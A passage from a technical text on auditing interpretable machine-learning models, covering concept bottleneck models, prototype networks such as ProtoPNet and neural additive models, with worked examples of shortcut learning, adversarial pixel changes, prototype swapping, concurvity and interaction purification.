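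In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) gave a system called DeepProbLog the correct arithmetic rule but no concept labels. On the odd-or-even task, its F1 score was 0.99 for the label and 0.43 for the digits. When the task was to predict the exact sum, the scores were 0.98 and 0.99. They also mention driving models that confuse pedestrians with red lights because both mean the car has to stop. This confusion matters when a situation requires treating them differently.

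If the model has to learn the rule as well as the concepts, more can go wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the odd-or-even task but left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. They then tested it on the missing pairs. Some models also received labels for the digits, examples of the correct rule, or both:

| Extra supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
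|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digits only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Digits and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even with every digit labeled, the model did badly on the missing pairs because it had learned the wrong rule for combining digits.

### When the labels determine the concepts

Concepts are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly must have learned the right ones. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that this holds when the input determines every concept unambiguously and the concepts determine the label. Their proof also requires a condition on the label predictor. If two concept values lead to different labels, a mixture of them must never produce a more confident prediction than the more confident of the two predictions they produce alone.

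The remaining condition concerns shortcuts directly. Write $\alpha(g)$ for the model's reading of the true concepts $g$, $\beta$ for its learned rule and $\beta^*$ for the true rule. A model that always predicts the right label on the training data satisfies

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta^*(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

The condition is that only the intended pairs of reading and rule satisfy this equation. Bortolotti and colleagues count a pair as intended if it differs from the truth only in the order of the concepts or in a reversible renaming of their values, and the rule undoes the change. If concepts have no names during training, a person can match them to annotations afterwards. A model that reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 doesn't qualify, because nobody can recover the digits from its readings.

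Predicting the exact sum meets this condition, and the proof is short if the model's rule is fixed as addition. Two zeros add up to 0, so the model has to classify 0 as 0. A zero and any digit $d$ add up to $d$, so it also has to classify $d$ as $d$.

Most real datasets break at least one of the conditions. A bird's leg may be out of sight, or two radiologists may grade the same knee differently. The theorem is therefore more useful for designing training data than for certifying a finished model. It shows that it helps to include many combinations of concepts and to train on several tasks that share the same concepts. A few concept labels can also help a lot. In the setting of *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, one labeled image per digit is enough to rule out wrong readings.

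Other remedies did little in experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues. Training the model to reconstruct its input, or to use its concepts more evenly, didn't improve the concepts. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to treat altered copies of an image alike, stopped the model from merging different digits but didn't make it identify them correctly.

### Concepts labeled by foundation models

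Many designers now get their concept labels from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared such labels with human annotations. In the table, precision is roughly the share of a labeler's claims that are right, and recall is the share of true concepts that it finds. The last two columns give label F1 and then concept AUC. The label-free model learned from CLIP and the standard one from people:

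| Images | CLIP's labels: precision / recall | Standard CBM | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 3D objects | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.31 |
| Celebrities | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.41 |
| Birds | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.25 |

The label-free model predicted labels nearly as well or better, but its concepts were much worse. The size of the gap is uncertain, because an AUC of 0.25 would mean that the scores usually rank images backwards, which unreliable labels would not normally cause. The ranking of the models is therefore safer evidence than the exact values.

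The choice of labeler matters too. On birds, Grounding DINO, which also draws a box around each concept it finds, reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, and a model trained on its labels had a concept AUC of 0.79. On the synthetic objects, its precision was 0.18. Because an automatic labeler's accuracy can vary this much between datasets, a designer should check a sample of its labels by hand for each new task. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) also calls these labelers' responses erratic, and proposes correcting the resulting models with a small number of human annotations.

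Tapli and colleagues offer a check that needs no annotations. For each image, they take the 100 concepts that a vision-language model scores highest, convert the scores into probabilities and calculate the entropy. If the concepts suit the images, a few should stand out and the entropy should be low. The maximum is ln 100, or about 4.61. On a set of 100 everyday classes, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for terms from Roman law. On birds, it was 4.31 for the human-defined attributes and 4.49 for the Roman law terms, so the model was barely more selective among bird attributes than among legal terms.

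A concept with a plausible label may also respond to the wrong part of the image, or be detected when it isn't in the image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls detecting an absent concept "concept hallucination". *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes a test for whether a concept responds to the right place, in which the auditor deletes the concept's region and checks how much of the score remains. Saralajew and colleagues cite results from a test of this kind in which label-free models kept 87% to 90% of their concept scores.

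### Accurate concepts and the features behind them

Even accurate human labels say little about how a network produces its concept scores. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, examined the filters inside the concept encoder, which are learned detectors for visual patterns. They sorted the filters into groups that tend to respond together. Group coherence measures how consistently the filters in a group track the same concept, and concept coverage measures how many of a concept's relevant filters are in one group. They combine the two into an integrity score:

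$$\text{CIS}=\sqrt{\text{GC}\times\text{CC}}$$

In tests on birds, a concept embedding model had slightly higher concept accuracy than a standard model (91.5% against 90.8%) but a lower integrity score (0.36 against 0.50). Training the standard model to form more distinct groups raised its integrity score to 0.62 and barely changed its concept accuracy (90.6%). Concept accuracy therefore didn't show how the models organized the evidence for their concepts.

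The integrity score doesn't test what a group of filters means, because a group could score well even if all its filters responded to a hospital's marker. The score also depends on the number of groups. For the same design, it fell from 0.69 with 8 groups to 0.38 with 64. Each result comes from a single training run.

Their background test is easier to interpret. When they masked everything except the bird, the standard model's concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3%, and its species accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.0%. Masked photographs look unlike anything in training, which may explain part of the drop. Still, an auditor who measured only concept accuracy would badly underestimate the effect on species predictions.

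### A procedure for testing a concept

The auditor should first write down what the concept is supposed to mean. If "red tail" means that the species has a red tail, a model may reasonably infer it from the head. If it means that a red tail is visible, inferring it from the head is a fault, even when the answer is correct.

She should then edit images so that one concept changes and everything else stays the same. For the bone-spur unit, she could ask a radiologist to help remove spurs from some x-rays and add them to others, and do the same with the marker. Suppose a graded version of the unit gives these average scores:

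| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Spurs | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| No spurs | 0.94 | 0.05 |

Adding spurs raises the score by 0.02 with the marker and 0.05 without it, an average of 0.035. Adding the marker raises the score by 0.86 with spurs and 0.89 without them, an average of 0.875, so the unit detects the marker.

Edits can mislead if they leave traces, since a model may react to a smudge or a black rectangle instead of the missing part. The auditor should therefore make a similar edit somewhere irrelevant and compare the effects, as Saralajew and colleagues did with random masks. She should also record any changes in the other concept scores, which an edit to one concept shouldn't affect.

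Real images in which the usual correlations don't hold provide a separate check. Only 40 of the 1,000 x-rays in the original test set break the link between the marker and spurs, and the unit gets all of them wrong. If she gives equal weight to the four combinations of marker and spurs, the unit's accuracy falls from 96% to 50%. If there are too few x-rays that break the link, she needs to collect more, ideally from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

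She should also break down errors by hospital, machine and patient group, and count false alarms and missed cases separately. Among the 1,000 x-rays, the unit makes 20 false alarms, all at the specialist clinic, and misses 20 cases, all at the other clinic. These errors cancel out, so the unit reports the correct total of 500 knees with spurs, and the overall rate would look perfect.

As with rare inputs, these checks work best when the auditor already suspects a particular feature. Saliency maps can help the auditor choose what to test, but they may not reveal a feature nobody has thought of.

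### The encoder is still a deep network

In a concept bottleneck model, only the part after the concept encoder is readable. With 112 concepts and 200 bird species, a linear label predictor has 22,400 weights, and a person can look up how much each concept counts toward each species. ResNet-18, a typical encoder, has about 11 million weights and is the same kind of network that people use for ordinary image classification. Huang and colleagues call the encoder's mapping from images to concepts a black box.

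An auditor can test the encoder's behavior and study its internal features, but she can't tell what a concept means from its name or from the weights applied to it. In 2022, cryptographers proved under standard assumptions that someone can plant behavior in a learned model that no efficient test will detect. This limit still applies to the encoder when the last layer is readable.

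## Auditing prototype networks

Prototype networks label their units with pictures instead of names. ProtoPNet, a design by Chen and colleagues that many later ones build on, shows the user a patch of a training photograph beside the part of the new photograph that matched it. The encoder is the same kind of deep network as in a concept bottleneck model, so an auditor again has to check whether each unit responds to what its label shows. A picture is also a vaguer label than a name. A match between two tails could depend on their color, their shape or the graininess of both photographs, and the display would look the same in each case.

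### From photograph to species score

ProtoPNet's bird classifier turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. It then compares every cell's vector with 2,000 prototype vectors. The similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, rises steeply as the squared distance $d^2$ between the two vectors shrinks. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6 and an exact match gives 9.2. For each prototype, the classifier uses only the highest of the 49 scores.

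Each species' total is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that start at 1 for its own prototypes and −0.5 for all the others. A final stage of training pushes the negative weights toward zero, so the network relies less on evidence such as "this isn't a sparrow". For one red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype head with a score of 6.499 and the wing a prototype wing with a score of 4.392. With weights of 1, these two matches would add about 10.9 to the species' total.

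### Projection and the displayed patch

For most of training, a prototype is just a vector, and no photograph corresponds to it. Projection replaces it with the nearest cell vector from any training photograph of the same species:

$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal Z_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal Z_j$ is the set of those cell vectors. Each prototype now has a source photograph. To choose which part to show, the software compares the prototype with every cell of that photograph, enlarges the grid of scores to full size and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels.

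Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move little and the top two species' totals are at least $2\Delta$ apart, where

$$\Delta=m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

for $m$ prototypes per species and some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With ten prototypes, $\Delta$ is never below 10 ln 2, or about 6.9, so the theorem covers only photographs where the winner leads by about 14 or more. An auditor learns more by comparing the model's predictions before and after projection.

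The display can mislead in two ways. The network measures similarity by the distance between internal vectors, which may not match how similar two patches look to a person. The box can also leave out parts of the image that affected the score, because each convolution combines a position with its neighbors, and after dozens of layers a single cell can depend on much of the photograph.

### Compression and small changes

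In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether ProtoPNet's similarity scores agree with what people see. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed their training photographs as JPEGs, which leaves artifacts that people barely notice. A dataset could have uneven compression like this if its photographs came from different sources. Three networks trained on these photographs were 80% to 82% accurate when the test photographs of the same species were also compressed, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test photographs.

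The overall drop in accuracy understates the effect, because photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests and the whole drop came from the compressed species. If the two groups of species supplied about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the compressed species fell by 63 to 72 points. The networks had learned to use compression artifacts as evidence of species, but the display showed sensible matches between similar-looking body parts. Removing the artifacts sharply lowered the similarity scores and changed which prototypes scored highest.

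In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues searched for pixel changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 that would move a prototype's match to a different part of the photograph. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach after the change, with a higher score than the head had received. They tested 200 correctly classified photographs and could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of them with one encoder and 93% with another. The predicted species stayed correct in the examples they show, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

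Such pixel changes don't arise by accident, and nearly all ordinary image networks are vulnerable to them. The compression result matters more to a hospital that pools x-rays from several machines, and the problem can be fixed with less loss of accuracy. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed random training photographs regardless of species, accuracy differed by less than two points between the two tests, and accuracy on the original photographs was within two points of a normally trained network's. The similarity scores became steadier but still varied. Training against the small pixel changes cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 points.

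### Influence from outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a match depends on pixels that aren't highlighted for the user. They drew a box around the strongest match in each test photograph, then searched for changes outside the box that would weaken the match. If the score depended only on the boxed pixels, no change outside the box could affect it.

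The audit covered ProtoPNet and three successors. TesNet compares directions instead of distances, ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. It also included versions of these networks trained to reduce the problem. The table gives the result for the standard network, then for the best of these versions. "Box shift" is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

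| Network | Fall in score | Box shift | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% → 1.7% | 24.0% → 8.5% | 76.4% → 76.5% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% → 0.1% | 16.0% → 9.0% | 81.6% → 82.6% | 75.8% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% → 8.4% | 31.8% → 30.0% | 80.8% → 81.2% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% → 1.7% | 27.7% → 20.7% | 82.5% → 82.9% | 70.4% → 78.0% |

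The training has two parts. One covers random rectangles of the training photographs with gray or noise. The other runs a photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box blacked out, and penalizes the difference between the two grids of similarity scores, $s$ and $\bar s$:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\lVert s-\bar s\rVert_2$$

Random covering alone reduced ProtoPNet's fall in score to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%, with almost no extra training time. The penalty adds about 40% to training time, and a heavy penalty lowered ProtoTree's accuracy by ten points, so I would start with random covering.

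The benchmark searches for the most damaging background changes, so ordinary ones should usually have smaller effects. It also tests only the location of the evidence, so a match that depends on compression artifacts inside the box would pass.

### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

If the displayed patches explain how a network recognizes birds, replacing them with patches of cars should ruin it. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tried this on ProtoViT, a newer prototype network built on a vision transformer. They trained it on birds as usual, replaced each prototype with the most similar piece of a car photograph and trained it a little more. They also tried photographs of 13 bird species that weren't in the dataset. Accuracy at recognizing the original 200 species was:

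| Encoder | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The two better encoders lost 2.5 and 1.5 points with car prototypes. One of the networks correctly identified a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye matched a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

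Some geometry suggests why this works. For a cell vector $z$ and two prototypes,

$$\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2-\lVert z-p_k\rVert^2=2z\cdot(p_k-p_j)+\lVert p_j\rVert^2-\lVert p_k\rVert^2$$

so each pair of distances supplies one linear equation for $z$. If $z$ has 128 numbers, 129 prototypes in general position are enough to determine it exactly, whatever their photographs show. ProtoPNet has 2,000. It keeps only the best match for each prototype, and ProtoViT compares directions, so the argument doesn't carry over in full. But it resembles the result that random words can replace named concepts in a CLIP-based model. Given enough reference points, the last layer can work with almost any of them.

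Any auditor would notice car patches. The column for other bird species is more worrying, because those patches would look plausible and swapping them in lowered accuracy by at most 4.8 points. The auditor can catch such a swap by asking for each prototype's source photograph, checking that it belongs to the right species in the training set, and running it through the encoder to confirm that one cell of the output matches the stored vector exactly. Even if every prototype passes these checks, the network's accuracy is not evidence that the pictures explain its decisions.

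Baniecki and Biecek also found that planted triggers can change a prototype network's prediction while its displayed explanation still looks normal.

### How people judge the matches

The display is useful only if people can tell a good match from a bad one. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants, using explanations from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heatmap methods. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation but without the class name, and had to pick the correct one. They chose correctly 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. These figures illustrate a pattern across the study and don't measure prototype networks alone. However, the study also found that people's similarity ratings differed from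 the prototype networks' own.

Participants still preferred to have explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 points more accurate. So people may give up accuracy for explanations that do little to help them spot errors.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the study's design on the grounds that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that the study hid the similarity scores the network uses to classify. The first objection is fair for the similarity ratings. The second is weaker for the four-way choice, because participants who saw the scores could have copied the network by picking the highest total.

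An auditor's own impression of the matches is therefore weak evidence. She could instead show reviewers matches from right and wrong predictions, without saying which are which, and count how often they can tell whether the prediction was right.

### How many matches it takes to fix a prediction

A display of the strongest matches can also omit matches that decide the outcome. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show this with an invented classifier for two kinds of penguin:

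| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, photograph A | Score, photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Both photographs score 115 for royal, but photograph A scores 47 for emperor and photograph B scores 137. If the display shows only the strongest match, both get the same explanation, a royal's beak with a score of 8, even though the predictions differ.

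Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every set of scores consistent with it gives the same prediction. For photograph A, showing the two strongest matches is enough. Every hidden score is then at most 3, so even in the worst case emperor's lead over royal is

$$10\cdot3+10\cdot3+(7-5)\cdot3-10\cdot8=-14$$

In real networks, a sufficient explanation took on average about 239 prototype matches for birds and 25 for cars. The usual ten were enough only for handwritten digits. Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones (352 matches against 217 for birds, 141 against 12 for cars), so an unusually long explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction is wrong.

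Later work shows that the number of matches needed depends heavily on the network's design. In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) compared several networks on birds. ProtoPNet needed 314 matches on average and ProtoPool 67. PIP-Net, whose last layer has few connections and no negative weights, needed only 18. They report that PIP-Net had the shortest explanations on all three datasets, but their percentages suggest otherwise for photographs of pets, where TesNet needed about 16 matches and PIP-Net 30.

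Even if an explanation is sufficient, meaning that the listed scores determine the prediction, those scores may not correspond to anything a person can see in the patches. A network that had learned to match compression artifacts, for example, could still have short, sufficient explanations.

### Designs that avoid some of the problems

PIP-Net has no projection stage, which rules out the car substitution. It is also trained to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar internal vectors, which should help with harmless changes such as a shift in brightness. It explains a prototype by showing the patches that activate that prototype most. Its developers also intended it to abstain on photographs unlike its training data, but Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce this. Their PIP-Nets, trained on skin lesions or bone x-rays, accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and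 never abstained.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer that keeps the parts of a photograph separate inside the network and computes its class score as an exact sum of their contributions. In one test, the researchers replaced one part of a photograph with the same part from a photograph of another class. The new part's contribution pointed to the original class in at most 0.5% of cases and to the class of the photograph it came from in 57% to 80%. Every other part's contribution changed by at most 0.044. This is the best evidence so far that a design can stop outside information from reaching a displayed part, but it doesn't show which property of the part the network uses.

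Papers on recent designs often also report consistency and stability scores. *OPAL* (2026) defines consistency as whether a prototype keeps matching the same body part across photographs of its species, and stability as whether it still does so after noise is added. *Keeping Parts Honest* reports 67.8 for consistency and 93.4 for stability, compared with 63.0 and 79.3 for the strongest competitor. Both scores require annotated body parts. A prototype could score well on both even if it responded to camera artifacts on birds' heads.

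Baniecki and Biecek suggest using concept bottleneck models where security matters. They argue that these models have no prototypes for an attacker to substitute, that a person can compare a named concept with the image, and that any shortcuts would at least have names. They didn't test these claims, and they note that concept models also need adversarial analysis. I doubt that shortcuts would have the right names, since the unit labeled "bone spur" responded to a clinic's marker. But a name does give the auditor something definite to test, which a prototype showing a tail does not.

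### Tests for a prototype network

1. Swap the prototypes. Replace them with patches from unrelated photographs, retrain the last layer and compare accuracy. If it hardly falls, the developer can't cite accuracy as evidence that the displayed patches matter.

2. Remove the matched part from the photograph. Deleting a match from the final sum proves nothing, because the total always changes by exactly the amount displayed. Suppose a head prototype scores 6.5 on the head and 5.9 on a neighboring cell. If hiding the head leaves that neighboring score intact, the total falls by only 0.6, although the display credits the head with 6.5.

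3. Mask everything outside the displayed patch and see whether the score survives. Repeat this with gray, noise and a blurred background, since a network may react to the mask itself. If the score falls sharply with all three, it probably depends on the surroundings.

4. Apply harmless changes, such as recompressing, resizing or slightly brightening the photograph. Record which prototypes score highest and where they match, as well as the predicted class. Changing only color or only sharpness helps to narrow down what a match depends on, and *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a method for explaining learned prototypes. If the images come from several hospitals or cameras, give them all the same compression and compare the results by source.

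5. Check unfamiliar inputs. Give a skin lesion classifier some birds, some x-rays and, more realistically, skin conditions that weren't in its training data. Count how often it reports a strong match, and how often it abstains if its developer says that it can.

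## Auditing additive models through their shape functions

In an additive model fitted to a table, the readable units are the table's own columns. A person can reproduce any prediction by looking up one value on each feature's curve and adding these values to the baseline. Nothing else affects the prediction, and the value read from each curve depends only on that curve's feature. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total is in log-odds, which makes the curves a little harder to read. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%.

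This restriction sometimes reduces accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, their neural additive model scored 0.830 and an unrestricted network scored 0.832. On California house prices, the additive model's error was 0.562 and the unrestricted network's was 0.492.

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, describes a way to check the guarantee using only a model's outputs. Take two inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$, swap feature $i$ between them to get $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde x^{(i)}$, and compare the totals:

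$$Q_i=f(x)+f(\tilde x)-f(x^{(i)})-f(\tilde x^{(i)})$$

An additive model adds up the same curve values before and after the swap, so $Q_i$ is zero. The check is most useful for models made additive by pruning an ordinary network. In one such model, the training software kept changing connection weights that pruning had set to zero. The departure from additivity grew from about 0.000001 to 0.03, but this did not show in the accuracy.

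### The asthma curve

In the best-known success of these models, recounted by Di Cecco, Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to pneumonia patients' records in 2015 and found that having asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated asthmatic patients with pneumonia as urgent cases, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

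A deep network could have used the same rule without anyone noticing. The additive model's plot made the rule visible, so people who knew medicine could see that it was dangerous. But to explain why asthma appeared to help, they also had to know how hospitals handle asthma, which the plot didn't show.

An auditor needs to see the curves themselves, because explanations of single decisions can leave out too much. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, show how a lender can give every rejected applicant a faithful reason and still keep most of its model secret. For example, if the model rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, the lender can tell a 19-year-old that it rejected him because his income is below $5,000 and he is 20 or younger. This explanation is faithful by their definition, but it conceals that his age made no difference. They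 write that sparse additive models with step-shaped curves are the most common models for financial risk scoring, so the problem is practical.

### Correlated features and curves that cancel

Suppose a table contains two sensor readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that have always been identical, and the outcome equals the reading. The model

$$x_1+10\sin x_1-10\sin x_2$$

predicts every row perfectly, because the two waves cancel. If the second sensor then fails and reports 0 while the first reports 1.57, the model predicts about 11.6.

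Adding the two plotted values also gives 11.6, so the plots are accurate, but each curve is misleading when read alone. Agarwal and colleagues measure a feature's importance as the average distance, over the data, between its curve and that curve's mean. If the readings are spread evenly between −π and π, $x_1$ has an importance of 7.9 and $x_2$ of 6.4. A model that outputs just $x_1$ makes the same predictions on this data, but its importances are 1.6 and 0.

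This is concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it relative to the set of curves that a model is allowed to use. Leaving aside constant curves, it occurs when the set contains curves $g_1,\dots,g_p$ such that

$$c_0+\sum_i g_i(x_i)=0\quad\text{for every row of the data}$$

Adding any multiple of this sum to a fitted model changes its curves but not its predictions on those rows. In the sensor example, $g_1$ is the sine function, $g_2$ is its negative and the multiple is 10.

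Features that are only similar cause nearly the same problem. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three features, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, and $X_5$ was roughly the square of another feature, $X_3$. A neural additive model that used the right three features had an average error of 0.528. With $X_3$ in place of $X_5$, the error was 0.539, a smaller difference than the typical variation between training runs. The second model's plots show an effect of $X_3$ that belongs to $X_5$, and the errors are too close to justify preferring either model.

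Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity by adding a penalty to the training loss, the average correlation between the contributions of each pair of features:

$$R_\perp=\frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i),f_j(x_j)\big)\big|$$

On California Housing, a standard dataset of house prices by district, the penalty cut this average from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the error from 0.59 to 0.66. Population and number of households, whose curves had largely canceled each other out without the penalty, contributed little once it was added. Each feature's importance also varied less across 60 training runs with different starting weights.

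For strongly correlated pairs, such as total bedrooms and households, the penalty tended to make each training run keep one feature and drop the other. An auditor who sees only one of these models gets a simple explanation that the next run might contradict.

Uncorrelated curves can also divide up a single effect in a strange way. If the two sensors always agree and their readings are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a model could use

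$$f_1(x_1)=x_1-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1),\qquad f_2(x_2)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(x_2)$$

These curves give the right answer on every row and have zero correlation, so the penalty is also zero. But one is a sawtooth and the other a step, when a straight line would be enough. Zhang and colleagues saw a related problem in an experiment with two strongly correlated features. As they raised the penalty, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly.

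The average can also hide a bad pair. Nine features form 36 pairs, so if one pair cancels perfectly and the rest are uncorrelated, $R_\perp$ is only 0.028.

In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) studied models that add an image's contribution to those of other variables, such as age. A large network can reproduce the age curve from its training images, so the split between image and age becomes arbitrary even though the predictions are fine. To fix this, they freeze everything except the network's last layer and refit that layer together with the other variables, using images that the rest of the network hasn't seen.

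They tested this by predicting heavy drinking from brain scans, after resampling the training data so that drinking was strongly linked to age. An ordinary network's AUC on age-balanced test data fell from about 0.70 to 0.62. The refit recovered most of the loss, but only when the two stages used separate data.

To test a finished model for concurvity, an auditor should export each feature's contribution for every row and look at the most strongly correlated pair, which in the sensor example has a correlation of −0.99. She should also try to predict each contribution from all the other features with a flexible model, which would catch the sawtooth. If she can retrain the model, she can overlay the curves from several runs to see which ones are stable. Finally, she should test the model on combinations of inputs that could occur but are missing from the data, such as one working sensor and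 one broken one.

### Pairwise terms

A curve for one feature averages over everyone in the data, so it can hide differences between groups. Agarwal and colleagues used the Florida arrest records behind the COMPAS debate to train an additive model with separate outputs for men and women. The race curve for men resembled the one from a single-output model, as one would expect when 81% of the people are men. But predicted risk was lower for Black women, and higher for white and Hispanic women, than for men of the same race.

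Many additive models handle such cases with extra terms that depend on two features at once. These terms create an ambiguity of their own, even when the features are completely independent. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ record whether a patient takes drug A and drug B, and suppose that risk rises by 1 only if she takes both, so the model is $x_1x_2$. Here are three ways to write it:

| Baseline | Effect of drug A | Effect of drug B | Pair term |
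|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 for both drugs, otherwise 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 for either drug or both, otherwise 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 for both or neither, −0.25 for just one |

All three give the same prediction for every patient. Someone who reads only the single-drug effects would conclude from the first row that drug A is harmless and from the second that it is dangerous.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, choose among these versions by a rule. A pair term should contain only what single-feature curves can't express. The functional ANOVA, a standard way to split a function into such parts, makes this precise by requiring every row and column of the pair term to average zero:

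$$\sum_{x_i}w(x_i,x_j)\,f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)=0\quad\text{for every }x_j$$

and likewise with the two features exchanged. The weight $w$ says how common each combination is.

Their algorithm, which they call purification, moves the averages out of the pair term. In the first version in the table, all four combinations are equally common. Among patients on drug A the pair term averages 0.5, so the algorithm subtracts 0.5 there and adds it to the curve for A. The pair term now averages −0.25 for patients who don't take B and 0.25 for those who do, and the algorithm moves these amounts to the curve for B. Centering the curves then gives the third version. Larger tables with unequal weights may need several rounds, though in tests nearly all the movement happened in the first round.

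The effect on real models can be large. Before purification, the pair term for latitude and longitude in a tree-based model of California house prices assigned the highest values to locations in the Pacific Ocean. In models of the COMPAS data, the main effects from boosted trees often had the opposite sign to those from other additive models. Purifying a boosted-tree version with pairwise terms made most of its main effects agree with those of the other models.

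Purified curves still depend on the distribution used to weight the data. If taking one drug is independent of taking the other, the purified effect of drug A equals the share of patients who take drug B. For the same model, that effect is 0.1 in a hospital where 10% of patients take drug B and 0.9 in one where 90% do. Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen changed shape in places depending on the distribution they chose.

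A developer should therefore publish the weights used to purify the model along with the curves. The auditor can then purify the model twice, once with weights from the training data and once with weights from the population it will serve, and treat any large difference as a limit on how far the curves can be interpreted. She should also inspect the pair terms and ask how many the model includes, since twenty features have 190 possible pairs.

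### Curves that act on something else

An additive model without a race column can still respond to race. Pfeuffer and colleagues derive what happens when a model omits a variable $Z$ that has its own effect $f_Z$ on the outcome. With enough data, the curve for the remaining feature $X$ becomes

$$\hat f_X(x)=f_X(x)+\mathbb E[f_Z(Z)\mid X=x]$$

Suppose belonging to a group raises the recorded outcome by 1, and the group makes up 90% of one neighborhood and 10% of another. If the developer deletes the group column, the neighborhood curve will be 0.8 higher in the first neighborhood than in the second, even if neighborhood itself has no effect. Pfeuffer and colleagues also prove that forcing the predictions to be uncorrelated with the omitted variable doesn't, in general, restore the right curve.

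Agarwal and colleagues advise keeping race in the model during training, inspecting its curve and then setting that curve to zero. On the COMPAS data, the curve assigned a higher risk to Black defendants than to white or Asian ones. Their advice works only if the race curve captures the effect of race, rather than the curves of correlated features, and concurvity can prevent this. An auditor should therefore check how predictions differ by race after setting the curve to zero.

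Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, turn the idea of a proxy into a test. They look at an intermediate result $U$ inside a model, which in an additive model could be one curve's contribution or the sum of several. The model uses a proxy for a protected attribute $Z$ if $U$ is strongly associated with $Z$ and also affects the decision. They measure association by

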